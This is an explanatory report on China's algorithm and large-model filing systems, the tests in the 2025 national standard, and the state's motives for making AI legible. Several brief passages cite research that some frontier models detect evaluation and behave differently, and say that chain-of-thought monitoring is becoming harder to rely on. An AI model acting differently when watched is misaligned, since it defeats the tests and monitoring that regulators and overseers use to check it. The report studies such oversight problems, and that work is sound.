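# State interest in legible AI: China's algorithm registry and the prospects for international rules

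## What does it mean for AI to be legible to a state?

Governments increasingly require companies to register their AI systems, document them, submit them to tests or explain what they do. China runs the largest scheme of this kind. Since 2022 its main regulator of the internet, data and AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has required many companies to complete a filing (*beian*), in which they submit prescribed information about an algorithm or model and receive a number. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), Pi, Li and Singh counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations on the public lists as of November 2025. Such schemes pursue what political scientists call legibility. For AI, this is the degree to which a particular overseer can find out what a system is, what it does and why.

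A filing by Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, illustrates how an algorithm can be more legible to a regulator than to the public. The filing covers "hot search", Weibo's ranked list of trending topics. On the public page, Weibo explained in about a line that it adds up a topic's search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, remark that an observer who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed this. But they also read the CAC's user manual for companies and found that the regulator asks for a good deal of information that it does not publish, including a security self-assessment in which the company describes its system's risks and safeguards.

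Members of the public can learn from Weibo's page that the ranking exists, that Weibo runs it and that it is based on some measure of popularity. They cannot work out from the page why a topic holds a particular rank, or whether an employee has removed a topic ranked above it. An official with the longer report also knows which data the company declared and which risks it chose to mention, but still relies on the company's own account, since companies do not appear to hand over their code. Because the self-assessments are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much the official has learned. Sheehan and Du could say only that the reports might be anything from cursory to comprehensive.

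### Scott's account of legibility

The concept of legibility comes from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which began as an attempt to explain why states so often try to settle nomads and other people who move around. Scott came to see these efforts as part of a larger attempt to make society legible. The premodern state knew very little about what its subjects owned and harvested, where they lived, or even who they were. Officials needed this information to tax and conscript people and prevent rebellion, so they introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, land registers and censuses. Scott compares the results to abridged maps because they show only the parts of society that interest officials. When Florence tried to record its inhabitants and their wealth in 1427, about a third of households in the city declared a second name, but only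 a tenth did in the countryside, where the state hardly reached.

Scott does not treat legibility as sinister in itself, because the same registers that help a despot round up a minority also make citizenship and poor relief possible. Governments with very different politics can therefore want the same instrument for making AI legible.

He returned to the subject in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the web magazine Cato Unbound, with an example from Connecticut. People in the town of Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road. These names are legible to residents, but several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so the state calls it Route 77 to make it legible to outsiders such as ambulance dispatchers.

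An outsider who cannot read the local system needs a local guide, and Scott points out that the guide can manipulate the outsider. A regulator who relies on a company's security self-assessment is in a similar position, with the company as the guide. Record-keeping also changes the things recorded. After France introduced a tax on doors and windows, peasants built houses with fewer of them. Foresters in Prussia and Saxony, having learned to count timber, planted forests that were easy to count, with trees of a single species and age in straight rows. Yields held up for nearly a century before the soil was depleted. An AI company that must pass a prescribed test has an obvious reason to design its system around the test, and a regulator may come to prefer the systems that are easiest to inspect.

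Researchers have already applied Scott's idea of legibility to AI governance. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 documents on how three American localities consulted residents about public-sector AI and surveillance, including a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County and a police surveillance scheme in Detroit. Agencies recorded participation as attendance counts, coded feedback and compliance logs. They had no category for a demand that a system not be deployed at all, so such demands tended to drop out of the record. The paper is about public consultation, but a filing form for algorithms has the same limitation, because officials learn only what its fields cover.

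The analogy fails in one important way. Somebody in Scott's villages always understood what the state could not read, but it may be that nobody understands a large neural network, including the engineers who trained it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) illustrates the difference with COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its maker treats it as a trade secret, and anyone with statistical training could assess it if the law forced the maker to disclose it. Some frontier models, by contrast, can detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently, and Rost argues that even full access to their weights and training logs does not solve this problem. Disclosure rules work well against secrecy but are much less effective when the developer does not understand its own system.

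### Five levels of legibility

An overseer can find out more or less about an AI system, and one example can illustrate each degree. DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose language model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Suppose a user asks its chatbot whether a rumour about a failing bank is true, and the chatbot declines to answer.

1. The overseer knows that the system exists and who runs it. DeepSeek has two entries in the Chinese lists, and Pi and colleagues note that the earlier one appeared in June 2024, seven months before the famous launch. A careful reader of the lists could have known that the company had registered an algorithm, and nothing about how it treats rumours.
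2. The overseer has documents about the system. These might cover its data sources, its architecture and the keywords that the company blocks. An official could check whether "bank run" is on the list, provided that the company wrote the list honestly and keeps it current.
3. The overseer has tested the system's behaviour. An official might ask about a hundred troubled banks and find that the chatbot declines ninety times. This result does not depend on the company's word, but it covers only the questions that the official thought to ask, and it gives a frequency without a reason.
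4. The overseer can follow the reasons for a particular decision or plan. DeepSeek's reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In those steps the official might find a line that classes the question as a rumour about financial stability.
5. The overseer understands the internal mechanism. That would mean knowing which computations inside the network produce the refusal, well enough to predict refusals on questions that nobody has tried. DeepSeek has published the weights of its best-known models, the billions of numbers that training sets, and anyone may download them. Possessing the numbers is a long way from understanding them.

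An outsider can reach one level without reaching those below it. A foreign laboratory, for example, can download DeepSeek's weights and test the model without ever seeing the company's paperwork. The upper levels are also harder to reach for some systems than for others. If Weibo's ranking really is a short formula, a document giving the exact formula and one evening's inputs would reveal both the mechanism and the reasons for that evening's list. No comparably short document exists for a large language model.

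More access does not guarantee a higher level of legibility either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, grades audits by four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest takes a few weeks and relies mainly on querying the model from outside. The next takes months and adds internal documents, samples of training logs, staff interviews and the ability to remove the model's safeguards. The levels measure how much access an auditor has to the company and how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion. An auditor with all of this access could still be unable to explain how the network arrives at a refusal.

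*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), a paper on transparency rules for algorithms, observes that different authors define the terms for a system's reasons and mechanisms differently or use them interchangeably. Explainability is the possibility of giving a person a usable account of why a system produced a certain output. The account may simplify a great deal, and it need not describe what happened inside the model. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings, including why it generated a particular output. The word also refers to research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from those workings.

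A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call monitoring it one of the most valuable tools for overseeing advanced AI. However, the text may not reflect everything that drives the model, and leading developers reported during 2026 that it was becoming harder to rely on. AI researchers use "legibility" more narrowly here. In the scoring guide of *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), it means only how well a person can follow the written reasoning. A separate score, coverage, measures whether all the reasoning needed for the answer is written out. An overseer needs both, but a chain of thought in the wrong language can get zero for legibility and full marks for coverage.

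### Legible to whom?

Four audiences matter for the politics of AI: the system's operator, the regulator in its home country, the public and foreign governments. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), an early paper on the different people involved with a machine-learning system, pointed out that those who create and own a system ultimately decide how much of it each of the others can see. They may restrict what outsiders see to protect intellectual property. For example, the maker of COMPAS, a tool used in sentencing, knows its method, but defendants cannot inspect it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method either when it ruled on the tool's use, and settled for telling judges to be cautious.

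AI systems can be disclosed to a regulator without being disclosed to the public, and vice versa. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of how American states govern AI, reports that the duties now in force in North Carolina make the state's own AI systems visible and require agencies to give notice of them. But residents cannot invoke a right to that notice, so a person may never learn that AI influenced a decision about them. Britain's register of government algorithms is closer to the reverse. Departments publish detailed records that anyone can search, but no regulator reviews or verifies them.

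The operator usually knows the most about an AI system, but not always. A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model may know less about the model than the regulator that company filed with.

Foreign governments start with what the public can see, and they face extra obstacles. The CAC releases its lists as Word files in Chinese, which a reader must download and compile by hand. Rost could not read China's rules in Chinese and so left the country out of a comparison of six governance arrangements. Analysts can still learn a surprising amount. Sheehan and Du reconstructed some of the regulator's private questions from screenshots in the user manual, and Pi and colleagues found that registrations cluster in a few large firms, while three-quarters of registrants have filed only one algorithm. But this kind of research reveals more about the industry than about how any one system behaves.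 A foreign government can run its own tests if a company publishes its model's weights. Otherwise, it may gain nothing from even excellent legibility to the home regulator.

### From domestic oversight to an international rule

The states Scott describes wanted to understand their own societies, and the filing system likewise serves the government that runs it. A legibility norm, by contrast, would be an international rule or shared expectation that AI systems be built and used so that humans can understand what they do and why. Domestic filing systems could plausibly lead to such a norm. Governments that already demand documents and tests at home will have trained officials and companies used to the demands, so they would give up little by promising one another to continue. But each could keep that promise without showing its rivals anything, and a government may even value its filing system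 partly because foreigners cannot read the files.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) shows both tendencies. It was written by a largely Chinese group whose three leaders included a researcher from Cambridge. It asks countries to coordinate safety evaluations so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". It also acknowledges that military AI is an important part of the safety problem, but leaves it out. If rival states each want AI they can oversee at home, does that help them agree that all AI must be comprehensible, or only civilian and commercial AI?

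## What must companies file in China, and what does the regulator do with it?

A Chinese company that opens a chatbot to the public usually has to complete two filings with the CAC. The algorithm filing, introduced in 2022, is mostly paperwork. For the large-model filing, which followed in 2023, officials also test the model before the company may launch it. This difference is hard to see in the regulations because officials developed most of the large-model procedure in practice and wrote little of it into law.

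### The legal chain

Chinese authorities proposed the scheme in 2021, in the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Comprehensive Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms*. The document was not binding, but in it the authorities promised to severely punish any unlawful use of algorithms they discovered through filing, which suggests that they meant to use the files for enforcement from the start. Pi and colleagues note that Chinese agencies had long used *beian* in other fields.

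Filing became a binding duty on 1 March 2022, when the CAC's provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect. The provisions cover software that selects, ranks or pushes content to users. Article 24 requires a provider to file within ten working days of starting its service if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The provider submits its name, the algorithm's type and field of use, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Article 27 requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions", which it does not name.

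Who must file depends on the phrase about public opinion, which the regulations don't define. Pi and colleagues found that, in practice, the CAC applies it to all AI services open to the public. These include chatbots, image generators and the programming interfaces (APIs) that let customers' software call a model, even if a foreign company developed the system.

Two more sets of rules extended the filing duty to newer technologies. The deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, cover AI-generated images, video and voices. They require both the provider of a service and the company that supplies the technology behind it to file. Baidu has therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for the products it sells to businesses. The interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, covered large language models. Article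 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing as set out in the 2022 provisions, so on paper a chatbot developer had the same obligations to the CAC as the operator of a video feed.

All three sets of rules are departmental regulations, which rank below national laws but still bind companies. The generative AI measures apply only to services that a company offers to the public in mainland China. They therefore don't generally cover a question-answering tool for a company's own staff, as the lawyers Zhu and Lü explain in their guide *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?", 2026).

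### One chatbot, two filings

According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a company that wants to launch a chatbot with web search and ranking goes through what Chinese lawyers call dual filing. It submits the search and ranking algorithms to the central CAC in an algorithm filing, and the language model to the provincial CAC in a large-model filing.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes more overlap between the two filings. Bit Wise, the pseudonymous ChinaTalk newsletter contributor who wrote it, interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 who had guided AI companies through the process. According to this account, companies typically put the generative model itself through the algorithm filing first, then complete the large-model filing if the product is open to the public. The published lists support this, since nearly 88 per cent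 of the algorithm entries that Pi and colleagues counted concern generative AI.

Companies complete the algorithm filing online, starting with details about themselves. Each company uploads its business licence, its website licence or record number, its legal representative's identity papers and a signed letter of commitment. It must also name a person responsible for the algorithm and prove that it employs them, so that officials have someone to contact.

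Next the company describes the algorithm, giving its name, category and purpose, then its data sources, model architecture, how it works and what the company has done to reduce risk. Sheehan and Du found a screenshot in the CAC's user manual with fields for the name of every training data set, whether open-source or built in-house, and the source of the data. The company must also declare whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information.

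The security self-assessment follows a CAC template, with a separate one for each of seven categories of algorithm. The company in this example would probably need three: for generative AI services, information retrieval and ranking. The generative AI template requires the company to cover model security, data security, users' rights and how it polices content. The ranking template has a section on keeping content diverse but none on model or data security.

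Finally, the company describes the product, listing each way a user can reach the algorithm and what the algorithm does there. It also reports the number of monthly active users, the controls over personalisation and the protections for minors, and drafts a short plain-language explanation for publication. Officials then carry out what Pi and colleagues classify as a procedural check, and the CAC issues a filing number.

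For the language model, the company must also deal with the provincial CAC office offline. It hands over a longer self-assessment and four further documents:

- The model service agreement contains the terms on which people may use the model.
- The data annotation rules are the instructions for the workers (or software) that label training examples, for instance by marking which of two answers is acceptable.
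- The keyword blocking list contains the words that the company filters.
- The evaluation test question set contains the questions with which the company tested the model.

The company also creates test accounts so that officials can question the chatbot before launch. Some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other organisations, but Bit Wise could not find out which. If the answers do not satisfy the CAC, the company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on selected examples, and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. No official document sets out what the testers ask, although everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content security came first. Officials also tend to review a product more cautiously if it relies on foreign software services or infrastructure, according to Yin and colleagues.

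Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether the provincial offices run their own tests or forward the documents to Beijing. They also disagreed about whether a company applies for the large-model filing or waits for the CAC to request it. Practice may have varied between provinces, and several lawyers said it kept changing.

A company whose app directly calls somebody else's filed model, for example through an API, can complete a registration (*dengji*) with the local CAC office, which is easier than a full large-model filing. The office records who runs the app, which model it calls and what it offers. Zhu and Lü advise that registration is usually still enough if the company writes prompts for the model or connects it to a library of documents, but a company that substantially retrains a model may need its own full filing. The published rules do not specify how much retraining triggers this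 requirement. A company that runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the public normally needs the full filing.

### The tests in the 2025 standard

Companies can prepare for the large-model filing with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended, so companies have no general legal duty to follow it. But its drafters wrote it to support filing and registration, and Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark. Some of the largest filers helped to write this benchmark. The drafting organisations included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside universities and state institutes.

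| What the company checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by automated scan | 10% of the data | More than 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |

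The limits of 5 and 90 per cent come from the standard's main text. The other figures come from the vendor Tech Jack Solutions, whose guide also mentions a manual check of 4,000 training items. With these figures, a chatbot could pass even if it gave 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and answered 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse.

An answer is unacceptable if it contains any of 31 types of risk listed in an appendix. The company must screen its training data for 29 of these. The list derives from one in National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document of February 2024 that named more than 30 risks. Some of those, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, would be familiar to regulators anywhere. Others reflect Chinese censorship, including guidelines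 on how a model should answer questions about the country's political system and history.

The standard also limits how much a chatbot may refuse. The chatbot must decline questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and must answer all others, so a developer cannot comply by making its model decline every awkward question. In the earlier example, the chatbot's refusal to discuss a rumour about a failing bank might itself count as a fault, depending on whether the tester considers the question an obvious provocation.

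Other requirements concern how the company builds the model. It must filter all its training data and write separate annotation rules for data that teaches the model tasks and data that teaches it safe behaviour. At least one reviewer must approve every safety example, and the person who labels an example may not also review it. The company must regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave. Apart from that inspection, nearly all the checks involve counting training items or outputs, so a company can pass without explaining why its model gave any particular answer.

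Companies may not comply with all of this. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts, because competition in Chinese AI is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

### What officials receive and what the public sees

Little of this material becomes public. The published version of Weibo's "hot search" filing, for example, is a single page with a few short fields under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". The CAC's forms show what else a company like Weibo must provide.

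| Information | Officials | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Company, product, category, purpose and filing number | Yes | Yes |
| How the algorithm works | Data sources, architecture and logic | A brief summary |
| Names and origins of training data sets | Yes | No |
| Use of biometric or other personal data | Yes | No |
| Security self-assessment | Yes | No |
| Monthly users and protections for minors | Yes | No |
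| Source code | Apparently not | No |

Two more sections of the form are titled "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism". The manual has no screenshots of them, so Sheehan and Du could not tell what Weibo would have had to write there. An official who wanted to know whether staff can remove a topic from the ranking by hand might find the answer in one of these sections, or might have to ask.

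Companies do not appear to hand over source code in the large-model filing either. Pi and colleagues and Bit Wise each list the documents a company must submit, and neither list includes source code or model weights. Yin and colleagues say filings must cover "transparency and explainability", among other subjects. That probably means a written account by the company, since nothing in the published lists would let officials examine the model's workings themselves.

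The test accounts are the main exception to the regulator's dependence on paperwork. They let officials question a chatbot directly instead of relying on the company's description of how it behaves. Hot search is a ranking algorithm, so it would go through only the algorithm filing, which officials check without any comparable test.

### Registration or licensing?

Two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy came to opposite conclusions about whether companies need the CAC's approval to launch a model. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and needed no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. The difference matters because officials who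 can withhold a filing number until a model behaves as they wish decide which models the Chinese public may use, while a system that only records what companies report burdens them little and gives the government little control.

The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 described the algorithm filing as relatively easy and largely a formality, and the large-model filing as much harder, with repeated testing by the authorities. That difference could reconcile the two accounts, because Zhang's fits the algorithm filing, or the local registration of apps that call a filed model, while Sheehan's fits the large-model filing. Bit Wise concluded that regulators clearly had access to generative AI products before launch and could block them.

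Bit Wise draws on conversations with only a few lawyers, held more than two years ago, and their accounts conflicted on several points. But Pi and colleagues reached a similar view in 2026 using official documents, and described the Chinese system as "pre-market approval", though they could not observe how officials verify a submission.

For public generative AI, "licensing" is the better description, though the procedure lacks some features expected of a licensing law. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and tests. One lawyer remarked that a company cannot fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again, but some companies may repeat this process for a long time. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it rejects models. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that about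 45 per cent of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. The rest were not necessarily rejected, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to offer them to the public.

China moved from filing after launch to approval before launch without amending Article 24, which still gives providers ten working days from the start of their service to file. In April 2023, the draft rules on generative AI referred to a security assessment for new technologies and applications that had existed since 2018 and also involved the police. Some lawyers called the procedure that emerged that summer "security assessment 2.0". After the final measures were issued, the large-model filing, run by the CAC alone, replaced this temporary procedure.

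Article 17 of those measures refers companies back to the 2022 procedure, with its deadline of ten working days after launch. But it also requires a security assessment. Officials appear to have relied on this requirement when they asked for test accounts before launch and withheld the filing number until the tests satisfied them. Since a public chatbot may not operate without the number, the deadline no longer had any practical effect. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." The 2025 standard is a partial example of formal rules following practice.

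### How the CAC uses the filings

The filing number gives the CAC a simple way to find companies that have not complied. An app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, prominently or on its product page. Some app stores require an algorithm filing number before they list a new app, and have removed apps that broke the rules. A company that fails to file risks a takedown or a fine, and in extreme cases the people responsible may face criminal charges. Bit Wise reports that the CAC also stays in touch with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

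In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI applications and made missing filings and registrations one of its first targets. According to Zhu and Lü, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in the first phase. That total covers every kind of violation, so it does not show how many products lacked a filing. The lawyers also describe a company that assumed its app needed no procedure of its own because the underlying model already had a number. The local CAC disagreed and made the company correct the omission.

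The algorithm lists had 5,822 entries in November 2025, covering recommendation and ranking systems as well as generative AI. Tencent had the most entries, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. Some local governments pay companies for successful filings, which may have inflated the total. Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan per algorithm.

The CAC counts large-model filings by service, separately from algorithm entries, and keeps another count for apps that call a filed model. Adding the three counts together would count many products twice.

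| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | not available |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | not available |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed 497 large-model filings in the first ten months of 2026, according to the latest totals from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November. They completed 446 in all of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). App registrations more than doubled over the first ten months of 2026.

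Officials have evidently found ways to process filings faster. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. By February 2026 Beijing's authorities had cut the average filing time to two months, helped by one-to-one guidance for companies (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Beijing had 216 filed models by then, more than anywhere else in the country.

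The November notice also records a change to the filing details of only one service in September and October, although more than 1,100 were already on the list. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, and AI developers update their models frequently. Most updates therefore seem not to appear in the public record, whether or not companies report them privately.

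The public record has become easier to use. Pi and colleagues had criticised the old system because nobody could search or filter it. On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) replaced it with a single portal for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services. The CAC's launch notice, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), lists public access to filing information among the portal's purposes. Visitors can search by company name, filing name or filing number, among other details, according to ITHome's *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线，可一体化开展生成式人工智能、算法等备案* (2026).

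This meets part of the criticism. A user can check whether the number displayed in an app is genuine, and a journalist can look up a company without opening dozens of Word files. But listing every ranking algorithm in one province would also require filters by category and region, which neither the CAC's notice nor ITHome's report mentions. The CAC did not announce that it would publish more of what companies submit, so the self-assessments, data sources and test questions remain with officials.

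## Why does the Chinese government want to see into algorithms?

Chinese officials collect far more information about algorithms than they publish, and the history of the rules suggests four reasons for this. The Communist Party wants to control what people read and watch. Regulators want companies to answer for how their systems treat workers and customers. Central and local governments want a strong AI industry. Officials also warn more and more openly in government documents that AI could escape human control. Control of information is by far the best documented motive, since it prompted the rules and still accounts for most of what officials test. Concern for workers and customers also shaped the rules, and companies have changed their systems because of it. There is less evidence that the other two motives lead officials to look inside algorithms.

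### News feeds without an editor

The rules began with a dispute over a news app. ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012, and by 2016 its personalised feed had made it the most popular news app in China. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, reconstructs what happened next from state media and conversations with people who advised on the drafting. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao was a neutral platform that did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied the same month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

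In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. That December the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its social news feed with a channel that promoted the Party's account of events. In January 2018 ByteDance held an event on making algorithms "open and transparent", where its senior algorithm architect explained how the app worked. This did not satisfy the regulators, who evidently cared more about what the app showed people than about how it chose the content. In April the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app.

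According to Sheehan, the Party had always been able to find the person who decided to feature a story. But Toutiao gave that decision to an algorithm, which showed each user a different selection. In Scott's terms, this made the news less legible to the state, which no longer had a single front page to read or an editor to blame.

The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms were meant to restore both. They require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to set up ways for staff to intervene by hand in lists of top searches and hot topics, so that the lists reflect "mainstream value orientations". An official reading Weibo's filing for "hot search" can therefore assume that employees are able to move a topic, because the law requires it.

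The 2023 measures on generative AI extended this approach to chatbots. Article 4 requires both providers and users to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's official list of twelve values, which includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. It bans output that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. It also requires providers to make their services more transparent, but the content rules come with much more detailed tests, including the 2025 standard's quotas for acceptable answers and refusals.

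Enforcement follows a similar pattern. The CAC's 2026 campaign against abuses of AI targeted companies that had not filed their models, as well as poor moderation, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. But the first-phase results that the CAC reported in July mostly concerned content and accounts. Officials had removed more than 6 million items of illegal or harmful information, acted against 26,000 accounts and taken down nine open-source data sets.

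*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and labour as secondary concerns. The legal threshold for filing supports this conclusion because it is based on influence over public opinion, so a system that affects people's lives in other ways can fall outside it.

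Even so, officials had other grounds for acting against Toutiao. The app carried deceptive medical advertisements, and an employee of a different app told Sheehan that staff there added more sexual content to feeds whenever user numbers fell.

The idea of a register has a separate history. In 2016 a student died after bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's leading search engine. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for a register of algorithms, arguing that without one neither the public nor regulators could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money. Later, while the CAC was consulting on the recommendation rules, one expert pointed to a directory of the algorithms that New York City's agencies use. Sheehan could not establish which of these precedents mattered most. The CAC hardly needed a foreign model for a filing system, since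 it had already created one for blockchain services in 2019.

### Delivery riders and customers

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation called "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 per cent of food delivery in China, and their algorithms set the riders' routes, deadlines and pay. The article described riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet those deadlines, and some who died. It drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists, who had built on American research into algorithms. The article spread so widely that state media joined in criticising the companies.

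The government responded the following summer, when seven agencies told delivery platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set deadlines and to choose a "moderate" one. The CAC then added protections for workers to its rules on recommendation algorithms, though worker protection has little to do with the agency's usual concerns. Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the protections were added because of the *Renwu* article.

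Other ministries also influenced the regulation. The final version bans the use of algorithms for unfair competition, which the draft did not. Sheehan thinks this ban was probably added in exchange for the market regulator's signature. More than a hundred experts may comment on a single Chinese regulation, so the final text can reflect the priorities of several agencies and scholars.

| Who benefits | What the 2022 provisions require of companies |
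|---|---|
| All users | Tell them that an algorithm is in use and describe its basic principles; let them switch off recommendations and delete the tags used to profile them |
| Users whose rights an algorithm significantly affects | Explain the algorithm's decision |
| Minors | Do not push content that could encourage addiction or dangerous imitation |
| Customers | Do not set unreasonable price differences based on their habits or other characteristics |
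| Workers managed by algorithms | Protect their pay and rest, and improve the systems that assign orders, pay and hours |

Companies reacted before officials seriously enforced these provisions. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of the delivery platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan used the public part of its algorithm filing to advertise that it calculated four estimates of delivery time and gave riders the longest.

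The CAC and three ministries ran a broader campaign from November 2024 to February 2025, ordering platforms to inspect their own algorithms before officials checked them. Its targets included feeds that encourage addiction or trap people in an "information cocoon", excessive pressure on delivery workers, and the practice of charging loyal customers more than new ones for the same thing. The notice also told platforms to publish the principles behind their hot-search lists and make the lists more explainable. Officials wanted to stop people from paying to manipulate the lists, because this had misled users and interfered with the state's influence over what trended.

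Since then the authorities have moved from imposing general duties to seeking specific changes. In 2025 the Party's Central Social Work Department, which deals with gig workers among other groups, worked with other agencies on the algorithms of eight major platforms. *Science and Technology Daily* reported that it had extended this work to 25 platforms by September 2026. In August, Beijing's market regulator brought riders together with Meituan, Taobao's delivery service and JD.com. Jiemian News reported that the three companies agreed to pause the delivery timer while a rider waits at a red light.

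The CAC has also tried a "negative list" of things that algorithms on service platforms must not do. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published results from implementing negative list of algorithms* (2026), the agency held a meeting in February 2026 to advance a trial of the list. On 8 May it reported initial results for food delivery and other sectors, stressing the improvements. The results show that the CAC was still pressing platforms to change four years after the original rules took effect. They are weaker evidence of how much workers' lives improved, because they are the regulator's account of its own trial.

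By 10 November 2026, 18 major platforms in delivery, ride-hailing, couriering and freight had signed agreements on working conditions and algorithms, covering more than 25 million workers, according to China Youth Net's *18家重点平台完成算法协商，覆盖新就业形态劳动者超2500万* (2026). The platforms published their rules for assigning and pricing work. Meituan and Taobao's delivery service abolished fines for lateness. The courier SF Express promised 30 days' notice of major changes to pay, and several companies agreed that people, rather than software, would decide who was at fault in a dispute.

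A rider can check some of these promises without understanding software, for example by looking at a payslip to see whether an abolished fine is still being deducted. The agreements are good evidence that Chinese officials want companies to answer for their algorithms and can get results, but they do little to show that the filing system helped. Neither the Central Social Work Department nor China Youth Net's summary mentions filings, and the main steps came from a magazine investigation, public anger, and negotiations in which officials had the power to punish. Officials may have learned from the filings which algorithm did what, but nobody has shown that the filings revealed an abuse that workers or journalists had not already found.

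### Promoting the industry

Some local governments, such as Shenzhen's, pay companies for successful filings. They probably do this because they compete for AI companies, and a filing number is a convenient condition for a subsidy, since it shows that the company has a product it can lawfully offer. The payments show that local officials regard a filed algorithm as an achievement, but they are weak evidence that the CAC set up the filing system to build up China's AI industry.

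Industrial aims are easier to see in how lightly the rules treat companies. By 2020 regulators had decided to act on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos and recordings made with AI. Tencent, which owns WeChat and a large film and games business, had much to lose from a harsh law. That May, its research institute published a report that proposed the more neutral term "deep synthesis" and described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare. Sheehan found that the term had never before appeared in Chinese state media. In January 2022 the CAC used it in the title of its draft regulation. The new term also had a drawback for Tencent, because it covered far more than face-swapping, and the regulation that followed also applied to AI-generated text.

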